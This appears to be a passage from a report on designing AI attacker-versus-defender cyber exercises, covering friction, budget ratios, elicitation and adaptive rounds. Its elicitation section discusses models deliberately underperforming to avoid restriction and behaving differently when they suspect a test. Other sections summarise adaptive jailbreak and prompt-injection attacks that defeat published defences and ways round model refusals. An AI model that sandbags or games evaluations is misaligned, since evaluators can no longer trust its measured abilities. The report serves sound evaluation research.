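In an exercise, the testers can secretly make 2% of untested patches take down a service. A defender that skips testing for every patch will then lose points, and one that skips it only for patches that fix dangerous vulnerabilities will do better.

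### Signs of an unrealistic defender

If the attacker rarely succeeds, the defence may be good, or the defender may have advantages that real defenders lack. For example, it may know the attack plan, because its developers tuned it against the same attacker or because its instructions hint at the attack. Testers can check for this by switching to an equally difficult attack that the developers haven't seen and measuring whether the defence gets much worse. In *The MAL Simulator*, the trained defenders did significantly worse when Nyberg and colleagues tested them against a trained attacker.

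A defender may also be able to disrupt normal service without penalty, as the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did when they made every server unreachable. To discourage this, the simulator in *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) deducts points for every active defence at every time step, but only once for the loss of a target. Testers who don't use such a penalty can run the exercise with no attacker and count how many users the defender locks out. If it disconnects a third of the machines during that run, its success against real attacks is little evidence that it can defend well.

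Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) report in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that the defender in the simulator for the second CAGE Challenge always sees the attacker's actions by default. They added detection probabilities they considered realistic: 50% when the attacker creates a new user account, 15% when it starts a new process and 5% when it opens a new session.

If detections are independent, a defender has a 60% chance of noticing an attacker who takes all three actions once. Not creating a new account lowers this to 19%, so imperfect visibility also gives the attacker a reason to avoid actions that are likely to be noticed. On a range with real software, testers can compare the attacker's record of its actions with the defender's alarms. If the defender notices nearly everything, it probably sees more than it would in practice.

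A defender can also be too weak. Before the main runs, testers can launch a simple, well-known attack that any competent team should stop. They can also check whether the attacker does any worse than with no defender, and whether the defender breaks its own tools. On the technology company's network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, alias2-mini ran 66 agents in parallel before it locked itself out, but most of their work had little to do with the attack.

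But a mistake can be realistic. Both defenders on that network left default passwords in place, and Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in their cloud accounts. Removing every such mistake from the exercise would make the defender stronger than many real ones. It is better to have an ordinary human team defend the same network and compare how often each side makes serious errors.

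Successful defences need checking as well. When the Opus 4.6 defender won on the military-grade network, it left several weaknesses that the attacker never got far enough to use. For example, it hadn't changed some default passwords, and its new firewall rules would have disappeared after a restart. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the win depended partly on early containment. Testers can find out how much by starting a few extra runs with the attacker already inside.

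### Reporting results for different amounts of friction

Since friction varies so much between organisations, a single win rate isn't very informative. It is better to repeat the test with low, medium and high friction and publish all the results:

| Friction (invented numbers) | Wait for approval | Machines with working sensors | Known flaws still unpatched | Last year's attacker wins | This year's attacker wins |
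|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 100% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Medium | 1 hour | 85% | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| High | 8 hours | 60% | 35% | 50% | 85% |

Here the new attacking AI adds 5 percentage points against a defender with little friction, 20 against one with a medium amount and 35 against one with a lot. Testers who ran only the low-friction case might conclude that the new AI hardly matters.

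The table changes three settings at once, so it doesn't show which one is responsible for a difference in results. A few extra runs that start from the middle row and change one setting at a time can help, but they may miss effects that depend on a combination of settings. For example, a long wait for approval may do a lot of harm if attackers still have a way in, but little if patches have closed every one.

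Another useful number is the delay at which the attacker wins half the time. In the race model, this happens when *D* equals *A*. If an attack takes four hours and detection and response take one, the critical wait for approval is three hours. If a new model halves the attack time to two hours, the critical wait falls to one hour. A hospital that knows its approval times can compare them with this number, even if it can't say whether its overall friction is "medium".

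### Would friction shrink under a serious attack?

Results from a high-friction exercise may be too pessimistic if organisations drop their usual procedures in an emergency, as some clearly do. A company under attack can let its AI disconnect machines without asking, and the patching in November 2026 shows that organisations can install urgent fixes within hours when they are worried enough.

Routine patching looks harder to speed up. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of flaw instances in the Qualys data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Organisations closed more of them than ever, but the backlog still grew. Abbasi cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for any process that depends on people to sort the flaws, approve changes and schedule maintenance. Abbasi proposes automated patching, which Qualys promotes. The steady nine-day median may instead reflect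 fixed maintenance schedules, which managers could suspend in an emergency.

Other kinds of friction don't depend on how hard people try. A company can't recover logs that it deleted months ago, and it can't patch an old control system if no patch exists. An attack can also add friction. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and the systems that handle logins. Defenders may therefore lose the tools they need for recovery.

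Emergency procedures also help only after somebody has recognised the emergency. In the race example, dropping the four-hour approval step reduces the attacker's chance of winning from 56% to 20%. But if the manager needs two hours of evidence before agreeing to drop the step, it falls only to 43%. Spies who go unnoticed for 122 days don't trigger any emergency procedures in that time.

Testers can build this decision into the exercise by starting the defender under normal rules and letting it declare an emergency at any point. An emergency lifts the approval requirement, but the defender loses points for every hour it lasts, so a defender who declares one at each false alarm scores poorly. Testers can then run the same attacks without this option to measure how much of the friction an emergency would remove.

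## Setting compute, money and preparation for each side

Even a defender with no delays can lose to an attacker who uses 200 times the resources on the same machine. Testers therefore have to decide how much each side may use. The *budget ratio* summarizes this decision as the attacker's resources divided by the defender's, in a stated unit such as tokens, money or time. Whether a ratio of 1 is fair depends on the unit.

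### Kinds of parity

Testers can also equalise *elicitation* before the match. This is the work of getting each side's model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, training and computing budget.

| What the testers equalise | Claim the result can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How well each model uses a given amount of reading and writing | Prices, which differ widely between models |
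| Money | How an attacker and a defender with the same funds would do | The defender may have much more to protect |
| Elapsed time | Which side can act sooner | One side may run many more agents at once |
| Training compute | What an equal investment in attacking and defending AI would lead to | How skilfully each developer used the computing power |
| Elicitation effort | The result doesn't come from tuning one side more carefully | What each side spends during the match |
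| Nothing: each side gets what it would really have | What would happen between this kind of attacker and this kind of organisation | Real budgets are hard to estimate |

Setting budgets in tokens rather than money can make a big difference. At the prices AISI paid, the money needed for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 would buy about 7 billion with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A laboratory that wants to know whether its new model is a better attacker than its last one should probably equalise tokens. For a hospital that wants to know its chances against a criminal gang, realistic budgets are more useful, even rough ones.

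### What more tokens buy

On AISI's range "The Last Ones", a tenfold increase in the token limit raised the number of steps Opus 4.6 completed from 9.8 to 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports results for five models on this range. Three were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens, so their scores partly reflect the limit. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview after completing most of the range.

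AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports similar results on other hacking tasks, from joint work with Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points:

*s*(*B*) ≈ *s*₀ + *k* log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the success rate at a starting budget *B*₀, and *k* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *k* is about 5.4 points. (The rule has to break down eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.)

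A single long run is affordable. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But a reliable estimate needs many runs, and testers tend to do fewer long ones. On "The Last Ones", AISI ran three of the older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million, so its results at high token budgets are the least certain.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. A criminal attacking for profit would probably stop near the lowest point, but a government trying to break into one particular ministry might spend far more.

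The same number of extra tokens may help a defender less than an attacker, because the defender gets less feedback. AISI's testers told the attacking models when they had succeeded, and a real attacker would usually notice too. But a defender who has patched a program gets no sign that the next attack will fail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested the effect of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that has little to do with hacking. Repeated attempts added 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Testers can give the defender some of this feedback by letting it launch known attacks against its own patches.

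### One target out of 200

Suppose each side has $10,000. The attacker picks one of a company's 200 services, such as email or payroll. The defender doesn't know which one, so it spends $50 on each.

In a simple model, every service has one serious flaw, and either side has a 10% chance of finding it if it spends $50. Each doubling of spending adds 10 percentage points, up to 90%. The defender goes first and repairs the flaw if it finds it. If the attacker finds the flaw with probability *a* and the defender with probability *d*, independently, the attacker wins with probability *a*(1 − *d*).

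| Situation (invented numbers) | Attacker spends on the target | Defender spends on the target | Budget ratio | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender must cover all 200 services | $10,000 | $50 | 200 | 78% |
| The attacker can reach only 10 services | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10 | 40% |
| The defender knows the target | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 12% |
| 1,000 organisations share one repair | $10,000 | $50,000 | 0.2 | 9% |

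In the first three rows, both sides have the same total budget, but the attacker's chance of winning ranges from 12% to 78%. A test on a single service with equal budgets would give the 12% figure, which greatly understates the risk to a company with 200 services. The second row suggests that the company could reduce this risk cheaply by taking most of its services off the internet and concentrating on the rest.

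The last row shows the reverse case, in which 1,000 organisations use the same program and pool $50 each to find and repair its flaw. If each had spent its $50 separately, an attacker who found the flaw could have broken into about 900 of them.

However, sharing software also helps the attacker, because one working exploit works against every organisation that hasn't installed the repair. The 9% is the chance that the attacker gets into all 1,000 organisations at once, and it holds only if they all install the repair immediately. Abbasi found that 35% of instances were still open after four weeks. If the same share of organisations hasn't installed the repair, the attacker's chance of getting into a randomly chosen one rises to 36%.

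### Plotting win rate against budget ratio

Testers should vary the budgets and plot the attacker's win rate against the ratio of attacker to defender budget, rather than report a single setting. Ratios of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, plotted on a logarithmic scale, would be a reasonable start. An organisation can then look up the win rate at the ratio it expects to face. The plot may also show the ratio at which the attacker wins half the time. In the example where the defender spends $50 per service, the attacker reaches that point by spending about $1,200, a ratio of 24.

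The attacker's chance of winning depends on the absolute amounts spent as well as their ratio. With a ratio of 1, the attacker in the example wins 9% of the time if each side spends $50 on the service, 25% at $800, and 12% at $10,000. The attacker rarely finds the flaw when both budgets are very small, and the defender has usually repaired it first when both are large. It is therefore best to draw a separate curve for each of two or three defender budgets.

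On a range without a defender, testers can plot progress against token budget from one long run by recording how many tokens the model had used when it completed each step. This is less reliable when a defender responds, because an attacker with a small budget might take more risks from the beginning, and the defender would then react differently.

### The price of finding and repairing flaws

Setting realistic budgets requires some idea of what defensive work costs, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, provides useful figures. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that the teams built fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs. For the final in August 2025, DARPA gave each of the seven finalists four hours of cloud computing to search 54 million lines of code, according to Cybersecurity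 Dive.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these combined results:

| Measure | Final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Other, real flaws found | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Total spending on computing and language models | $359,000 |
| Spending on language models alone | $82,000 |
| Cost per successful task | About $152 |

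The 77% and 61% are the combined results of all seven systems. DARPA also published higher rates of 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The higher rates match the same 54 and 43 flaws divided by 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

The $152 is an average over successful tasks of several kinds, such as demonstrating a flaw or patching it. Total spending was about $6,600 for each different planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one patched. These figures are higher partly because seven teams were searching the same code and duplicated each other's work. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports its cost in another unit, at $181 per competition point.

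Language models accounted for only 23% of the spending, so a budget in tokens would have left out most of what the teams used. A budget for the final alone would also have left out preparation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies gave the teams more than $1 million in model credits to test their systems during development. That is over 12 times what the finalists spent on models in the final.

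Repairing real-world software can cost more. After the final, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by March 2026. If DARPA paid the full amount, each flaw cost about $17,000.

No attacker opposed these systems, so the contest can help testers set a defender's budget but provides no win rates.

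#### Attack and repair on the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and repair directly. It used 40 flaws from 25 real systems, and organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. An AI agent had to find a flaw without hints, exploit one from a description, or patch one from a description. It had up to three attempts at each task. A patch succeeded if the program still passed its checks and a prepared attack no longer worked.

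These are the results for four of the eight agents. The last two columns divide the total token cost by the number of successes:

| Agent | Exploited | Patched | Cost per exploit | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% | $1.79 | $1.25 |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% | $1.74 | $2.34 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% | $2.33 | $2.75 |
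| Custom agent with o3-high | 37.5% | 35% | $13.07 | $21.29 |

Finding flaws without hints was much harder. Codex with o3-high did best, and it found only 5 of the 40, for about $25 each. A defender's budget that covers patching but not searching would therefore be much too small. (All of these are models from 2025, and newer ones are far better at finding flaws.)

The same agent's patches were worth $14,152 in rewards and cost about $45 in tokens. This shows that patching a known flaw can be very cheap, but it doesn't show that defenders have the advantage. The rewards measure what organisations pay for reports and fixes, which could be much less than the damage from an attack. Zhang and colleagues give no dollar value for the exploits because that damage is harder to quantify. The agents also never faced each other, so no attacker tried to get around a patch.

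### Work done before any attack

Defenders do some of their most valuable work long before a match would start. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs use).

Programmers often test such libraries by *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can miss the one input an attacker needs. Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into mathematical statements and proved that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash or a memory error. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

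The work on Claude's no-crash proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

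If an attacker tries to crash one of these entry points under the conditions of the proof, more tokens don't help, so the plot of win rate against budget ratio is flat at zero. Everyone who uses the library can benefit from the same proof, as in the example with 1,000 organisations.

But the proofs apply only to single-threaded programs in a model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. They don't cover flaws that arise when several parts of a program run at once, or faults in the hardware. And an attacker who can't crash the library may still be able to steal a password. A test on a whole network would show how much the proofs help once the attacker switches to other methods.

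Testers have to decide how to divide the cost of preparation that many defenders share. Suppose that proving a library secure costs $100,000 and 10,000 companies use it (invented numbers). Charging one defender the full amount would greatly overstate the cost of defence, while charging nothing would hide the cost of preparation. It makes sense to charge each company $10 and to report preparation separately from spending during the match.

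Attackers can prepare too, for example by collecting flaws in common software and waiting for a suitable target. Both sides should therefore get a preparation phase, and a few extra runs without one will show how much preparation affects the results.

### Why equal compute doesn't make an equal contest

A budget based on average use can miss short bursts of activity. In January 2019, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that had beaten two professional players of the computer strategy game StarCraft II, each by five games to none. DeepMind said that AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute on average than the professionals. Critics replied that the average did not reflect short bursts in battle, when AlphaStar controlled its units faster and more precisely than any person could.

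They also objected to AlphaStar's view of the game. A human player has to move a camera around the map, but AlphaStar could see everything visible to its side at once. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and one of the two professionals beat it in a live match. That version had trained for only a week, so a single loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped. The version DeepMind published in *Nature* later that year used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It still ranked above 99.8% of human players.

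The argument was about speed and information, so giving both players identical computers would not have settled it. On a cyber range, equal token budgets likewise won't make the match fair if the attacker may run 50 commands at once and the defender's monitoring software accepts one query at a time. Testers should report each side's peak and average rates of action, and what each side can see.

These differences don't always need correcting. A real attacker may well be faster than a real defender, in which case the test should keep the difference. But readers need to know whether a win came from better decisions or from faster access.

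### When one side is further from its best

A model can also lose because the testers elicited less of its ability than they could have. This is a particular problem in a contest, where poor elicitation on one side looks like skill on the other.

**Tools.** In *BountyBench*, o3-high patched 90% of the flaws with Codex and 35% with a custom agent. It was much better at patching than exploiting with Codex, but slightly better at exploiting with the custom agent, so testing only one agent could have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the model is better at attack or defence. Zhang and colleagues think Codex's tools for reading and editing code help with patches but may not help with exploits.

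**Refusals.** Codex with o3-high refused to continue 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% for the custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Codex's built-in instructions to be "safe" caused the refusals, since their own prompts explained that the work had an ethical purpose. An attacker that refuses 14% of its runs and wins half of the others has a measured win rate of 43% instead of 50%. A criminal would probably rephrase the request or switch to another model.

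Developers can avoid some refusals by testing a version of the model with reduced safety training. For example, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Such a variant is appropriate for testing what the model could do if someone stole it, but a test of what people can do with the public product should include refusals.

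The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test by about ten percentage points, although the model still did far better than its predecessor. Better prompts may not make up for what the model never learned, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it further. A contest with the released version could therefore underestimate an attacker who does so.

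A model might deliberately underperform, for instance because it expects its developers to restrict it if it scores too high. This is hard to notice in a contest, since a deliberately failed attack can look like a successful defence. If a model holds back only when attacking, a contest with the same model on both sides will make defence look easier than it is.

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is in a test than if it thinks it is attacking a real company. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also reported that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models.

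These findings don't show that Mythos 5.2 underperforms in contests. But a cyber range with invented company names and no real customers gives a model plenty of reasons to suspect it is being tested. That suspicion could make an attacker underperform, or make it bolder if it reasons that nobody will get hurt, so testers should check for both effects.

### Checking that both sides are near their best

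No check can prove that a model has nothing left to give, but several together can catch the most common problems:

- Double one side's budget and leave the other's alone. If the win rate changes by more than a few percentage points, that side was short of resources. It is also worth comparing one long run with several short ones of the same total cost.
- Give each side's developers the same number of hours and the same number of practice matches, then test on a network that neither has seen. Publish how much each side improved in the last few hours of tuning.
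- Try at least two sets of tools for each side and use the better one. The best tools for attacking may not be the best for defending.
- Give each side an easier version of its job. An attacker should be able to exploit a flaw on an undefended machine when it has a full description, and a defender should be able to patch one.
- Count refusals separately for attack and defence, and repeat those runs with a clearer explanation or a helpful-only model.
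- Make some networks look more realistic than others, keep them equally difficult, and compare the scores. Comparing only the runs in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, since it may be suspicious without writing so.
- Train a copy of the model briefly on successful attacks or defences. A large jump after a few examples may mean that the model had been holding back, though it may also have learned something new.
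- Ask an experienced person to read some of the lost matches and mark the point where the model gave up or missed an obvious step.

In a hypothetical example, the attacker wins 40% of matches at first. Doubling the attacker's budget raises this to 42%, but doubling the defender's lowers it to 25%. The defender was short of resources, so the testers should keep raising its budget until the win rate levels off or the budget exceeds what a real defender could afford.

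Testers sometimes run out of money before the win rate stops changing. If only the attacker is still improving, they can report its win rate as a minimum against that defender. If only the defender is still improving, they can report the attacker's win rate as a maximum. If both are still improving, more money could move the win rate in either direction, so the testers should say that it applies only to the budgets they used.

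## Single matches and repeated rounds of adaptation

A budget also determines how many times an attacker can try. An attack that works 10% of the time looks weak in a single match, but an attacker who can make 20 attempts may be very likely to succeed. The odds depend on what each side learns from the failed attempts.

### Twenty attempts at one network

Suppose the testers restore the network and erase both sides' memories after every run. Neither side can learn from earlier runs, so the runs are independent. If the attacker has a 10% chance of success in each run, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

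An *adaptive round* is a repetition of the contest in which a side may change its methods after seeing earlier results. Suppose the defender studies each failed attack and repairs whatever it exposed, which halves the attacker's chance next time. The chances are then 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total over 20 attempts is

1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …) ≈ 19%

The first four attempts account for almost all of this, so the attacker gains very little by continuing.

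The attacker may also learn. If learning from each failure raises its chance of success on the next attempt by half, while the defender's repairs still halve that chance, the chance falls by a quarter after each failure (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

| Who learns from a failure (invented numbers) | Chance of success on the next attempt | Success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Unchanged | 88% |
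| Defender only | Halved | 19% |
| Both, the defender faster | Multiplied by 0.75 | 34% |
| Both, equally fast | Unchanged | 88% |
| Attacker only | Multiplied by 1.5, up to a limit of 90% | Over 99.9% |

All five attackers would win 10% of first matches, so they would get the same score on a test without adaptive rounds. Even after 20 rounds, it would be impossible to tell whether both sides are learning equally fast or neither is learning, unless the latest attacker also plays against the first-round version of the defender.

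An attack's success rate can fall from one attempt to the next even if the defender isn't learning. For example, the attack might always work on a tenth of the networks and never on the others. Then 10% of first attempts succeed, and all later attempts on the remaining networks fail. Running part of the series with the defender's learning switched off would show whether the rate falls anyway.

### Order, information and resets

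In many tests of AI security, the defender commits to a defence and the attacker then studies it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent reads), re-optimises its attacks for each defence the tester deploys. This order suits a security product that its maker updates twice a year. If the defenders can change their firewall rules overnight, the test should give them another turn after the attacker has adapted.

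How fast each side learns also depends on what it sees of the other. A real attacker notices that a stolen password has stopped working, but usually not why. If the testers gave the attacker the defender's records after every round, it would learn faster than it could in practice. If the attacker stayed hidden, the defender may not know that it lost. A sensible rule is to tell each side only what it would find out in reality, after any delay a real investigation would cause.

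Both sides also need to know why a round ended as it did. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform on which an attacking program and a defending program compete over a shared language model. After each round, the platform can give both programs hints based on the results. It also records whether the defender stopped the attack or the model refused by itself. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the model refused all 30 attacks by itself. A developer who saw only the score might have kept that defence for the next round.

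When the defender blocks an attack, ACEA still generates the model's response but does not deliver it. This shows whether the attack was dangerous or would have failed anyway.

Finally, the testers have to decide what to reset between rounds. If an intruder keeps its access from the previous round, the next round measures whether the defender can remove the intruder, not whether the intruder can get in. For most purposes, I'd be inclined to restore the network's data and remove the intruder, but keep the defender's patches and both sides' notes. Each side should also get a fresh budget, or a side that used most of its budget in the first round will look as if it had stopped learning.

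### Opponents who learn against a fixed program

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-a-side computer game Dota 2 and had just beaten the world champions. OpenAI wanted to find out how far people could exploit the program and whether they could beat it reliably (OpenAI, 2019). The program's learning was turned off, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so only the human teams could adapt.

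*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days. Excluding the 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned, its win rate was 99.0%. Only 29 teams beat it, 42 times in total. One of them won 10 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and the 29 teams won 24% of their games.

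If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, ten wins by one team would have been extraordinarily unlikely. That team may have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly, or it may have been very good. Comparing its early games with its later ones would help distinguish these explanations.

The first human win came in game 459. Someone who stopped the experiment just before then could have calculated, with 95% confidence, that people would win less than about 0.7% of games on average. This would have been correct, but it would not have shown that one team could win ten times. For a security test, the best opponents matter more than the average one, especially if others can copy their methods. Testers should report the best opponents' results separately and invite them back for new matches, since some of them will have been lucky.

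Language-model defences have fared much worse against opponents who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences, the success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. Human attackers also succeeded in every scenario of an online competition with more than 500 participants.

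The 1% describes an attacker that reuses known attacks, while the 95% describes one that can practise on the defence for as long as it needs. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to break each defence, and the defences didn't change in response. The 95% is therefore not the chance that a first attempt succeeds. A company that closes an account after ten suspicious requests would want to know the success rate within ten requests, which testers can find by plotting success against the number of attempts.

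### Attack and defence in Go

Researchers have followed attackers and defenders through several rounds in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, which plays far better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lost to amateurs, but it could lead KataGo into mistakes that people easily avoid.

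KataGo's developers responded, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested further defences. Each defence worked well against attackers that had already appeared, and much less well against retrained or new ones:

| Defence | Earlier attacker's wins | Retrained or new attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against ending the game too soon | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% |
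| Training on positions from the attack | 0 of 50 games | 47% |
| More of the same training | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81%, or 4% if the defender searched more |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

(KataGo's search settings varied, so the percentages show the pattern better than the exact size of each change.)

The nine-round experiment is the closest to what an exercise designer needs. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest attacker until the defender's win rate stopped rising. They then trained the attacker until it won most games at a set level of search or reached a limit on computing power. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to stay good at ordinary Go. A network defender likewise needs ordinary work between attacks, or it may learn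 to block everything.

Tseng and colleagues then played every attacker against every defender. Both sides usually beat their opponents from earlier rounds, so both had improved. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attacker did badly against that round's defender. The final attacker beat those defenders too, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Without that comparison, the results from those three rounds could have looked like a breakthrough in defence.

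The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had no access to the defenders from the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. If the researchers had tested only the separate attacker, and only when the defender examined many positions, they might have concluded that the defence worked.

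These results concern programs from 2022 to 2024. The attackers could practise freely on a copy of the defender that never changed. Criminals can practise in much the same way on a security product that anyone can buy, but not on a private network.

Training both sides together can still help. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking and a defending language model against each other. On one model, this lowered the success rates of four adaptive attacks from 45–62% to 7–25%. One of the four was the attacker from training and the others were general-purpose methods, so an attacker designed to break this defence might do better.

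### FlipIt and contests over lasting control

An intruder may get into a server on Monday, lose access on Tuesday and regain it on Thursday. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, modelled this kind of contest as a game with simple rules:

- Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server.
- Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a fixed cost.
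- Moves are secret. Players find out who had control only when they make a move themselves.

A player's score is

*β* = *γ* − *kα*

where *γ* is the share of time in control, *α* is the number of moves per hour and *k* is the cost of a move, measured in hours of control.

*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) applies the game to password resets. If a company changes a password every 90 days and an attacker steals it every 90 days without knowing the reset dates, the attacker has a working password half the time on average. If the attacker learns the date of the last reset, it can steal each new password almost immediately and keep access nearly all the time.

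The company can prevent this by choosing the intervals at random. If the intervals are exponentially distributed with an average of 90 days, the date of the last reset does not help the attacker predict the next one. An attacker who steals the password every 90 days then has access for 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the time. With a fixed schedule, the attacker would have access nearly 100% of the time if they knew the schedule and 50% if they didn't, so random timing is worthwhile only if the attacker might learn the schedule.

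A defender can also move so often that attacking isn't worthwhile. Suppose the attacker needs more than ten hours of control to justify each move. If the defender moves every nine hours, even an attacker with perfect timing gains too little. If the attacker can't see when the defender moves, it keeps control for only half the interval between the defender's moves on average, so moving every 19 hours is enough. This strategy requires moves that take the defender little effort. Bowers and colleagues suggest using virtual machines, which a defender can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes.

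Exercise designers can use FlipIt to score lasting control. The testers record who controls each system over several weeks, rather than declaring a winner at first access, and subtract a penalty from each side's score for the moves it makes. They can also vary what the players learn when they move: nothing, the time of the opponent's last move, or the full history. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to move, and a program like this could serve as an adaptive opponent.

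The main weakness of the basic game is that every move succeeds completely. In practice, a defender who reinstalls one server may leave the intruder on another. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes extensions with several resources, in which the attacker needs either all of them or just one. The first case fits a secret key that a company has split across several servers, and the second fits a network where any administrator's password gives access to everything.

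### Training against a growing set of opponents

A defender that prepares only for the latest attacker may forget how to stop earlier ones, and the two sides can end up going in circles. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called policy-space response oracles to deal with this. A policy is a complete way of playing, which on a cyber range could be a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and notes. The method works as follows:

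1. Start with one policy for each side, and play them against each other.
2. Use the results so far to choose a mixture of each side's policies, such as 50% of one defender, 30% of another and 20% of a third.
3. Train a new attacker to do well against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender to do well against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the collection, play the pairings that are still missing from the table of results, and return to step 2.

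A mixture that puts all its weight on the newest opponent recreates the problem of forgetting. A mixture of only the opponents that are optimal in the current table can leave a side unprepared for anyone who plays differently. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy at least a small weight.

Exercise designers can use the collection even without the training method, as a varied set of opponents for testing any new agent. But running every pairing gets expensive. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairings, and running each pairing ten times makes 1,000 runs. At the $85 that AISI paid for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6, the attacking side alone would cost $85,000. Testers with less money can keep the three or four opponents whose methods differ most.

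In a newer variant, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the policies as code. This could help testers see what a side has changed between rounds. With either version, an agent may still lose to an opponent unlike any in the collection.

### Running the rounds

A multi-round test could follow this procedure:

1. Before the first run, fix the number of rounds, the runs per round and what each side may change. For example, both sides may edit their prompts and tools for eight hours between rounds, but may not retrain their models.
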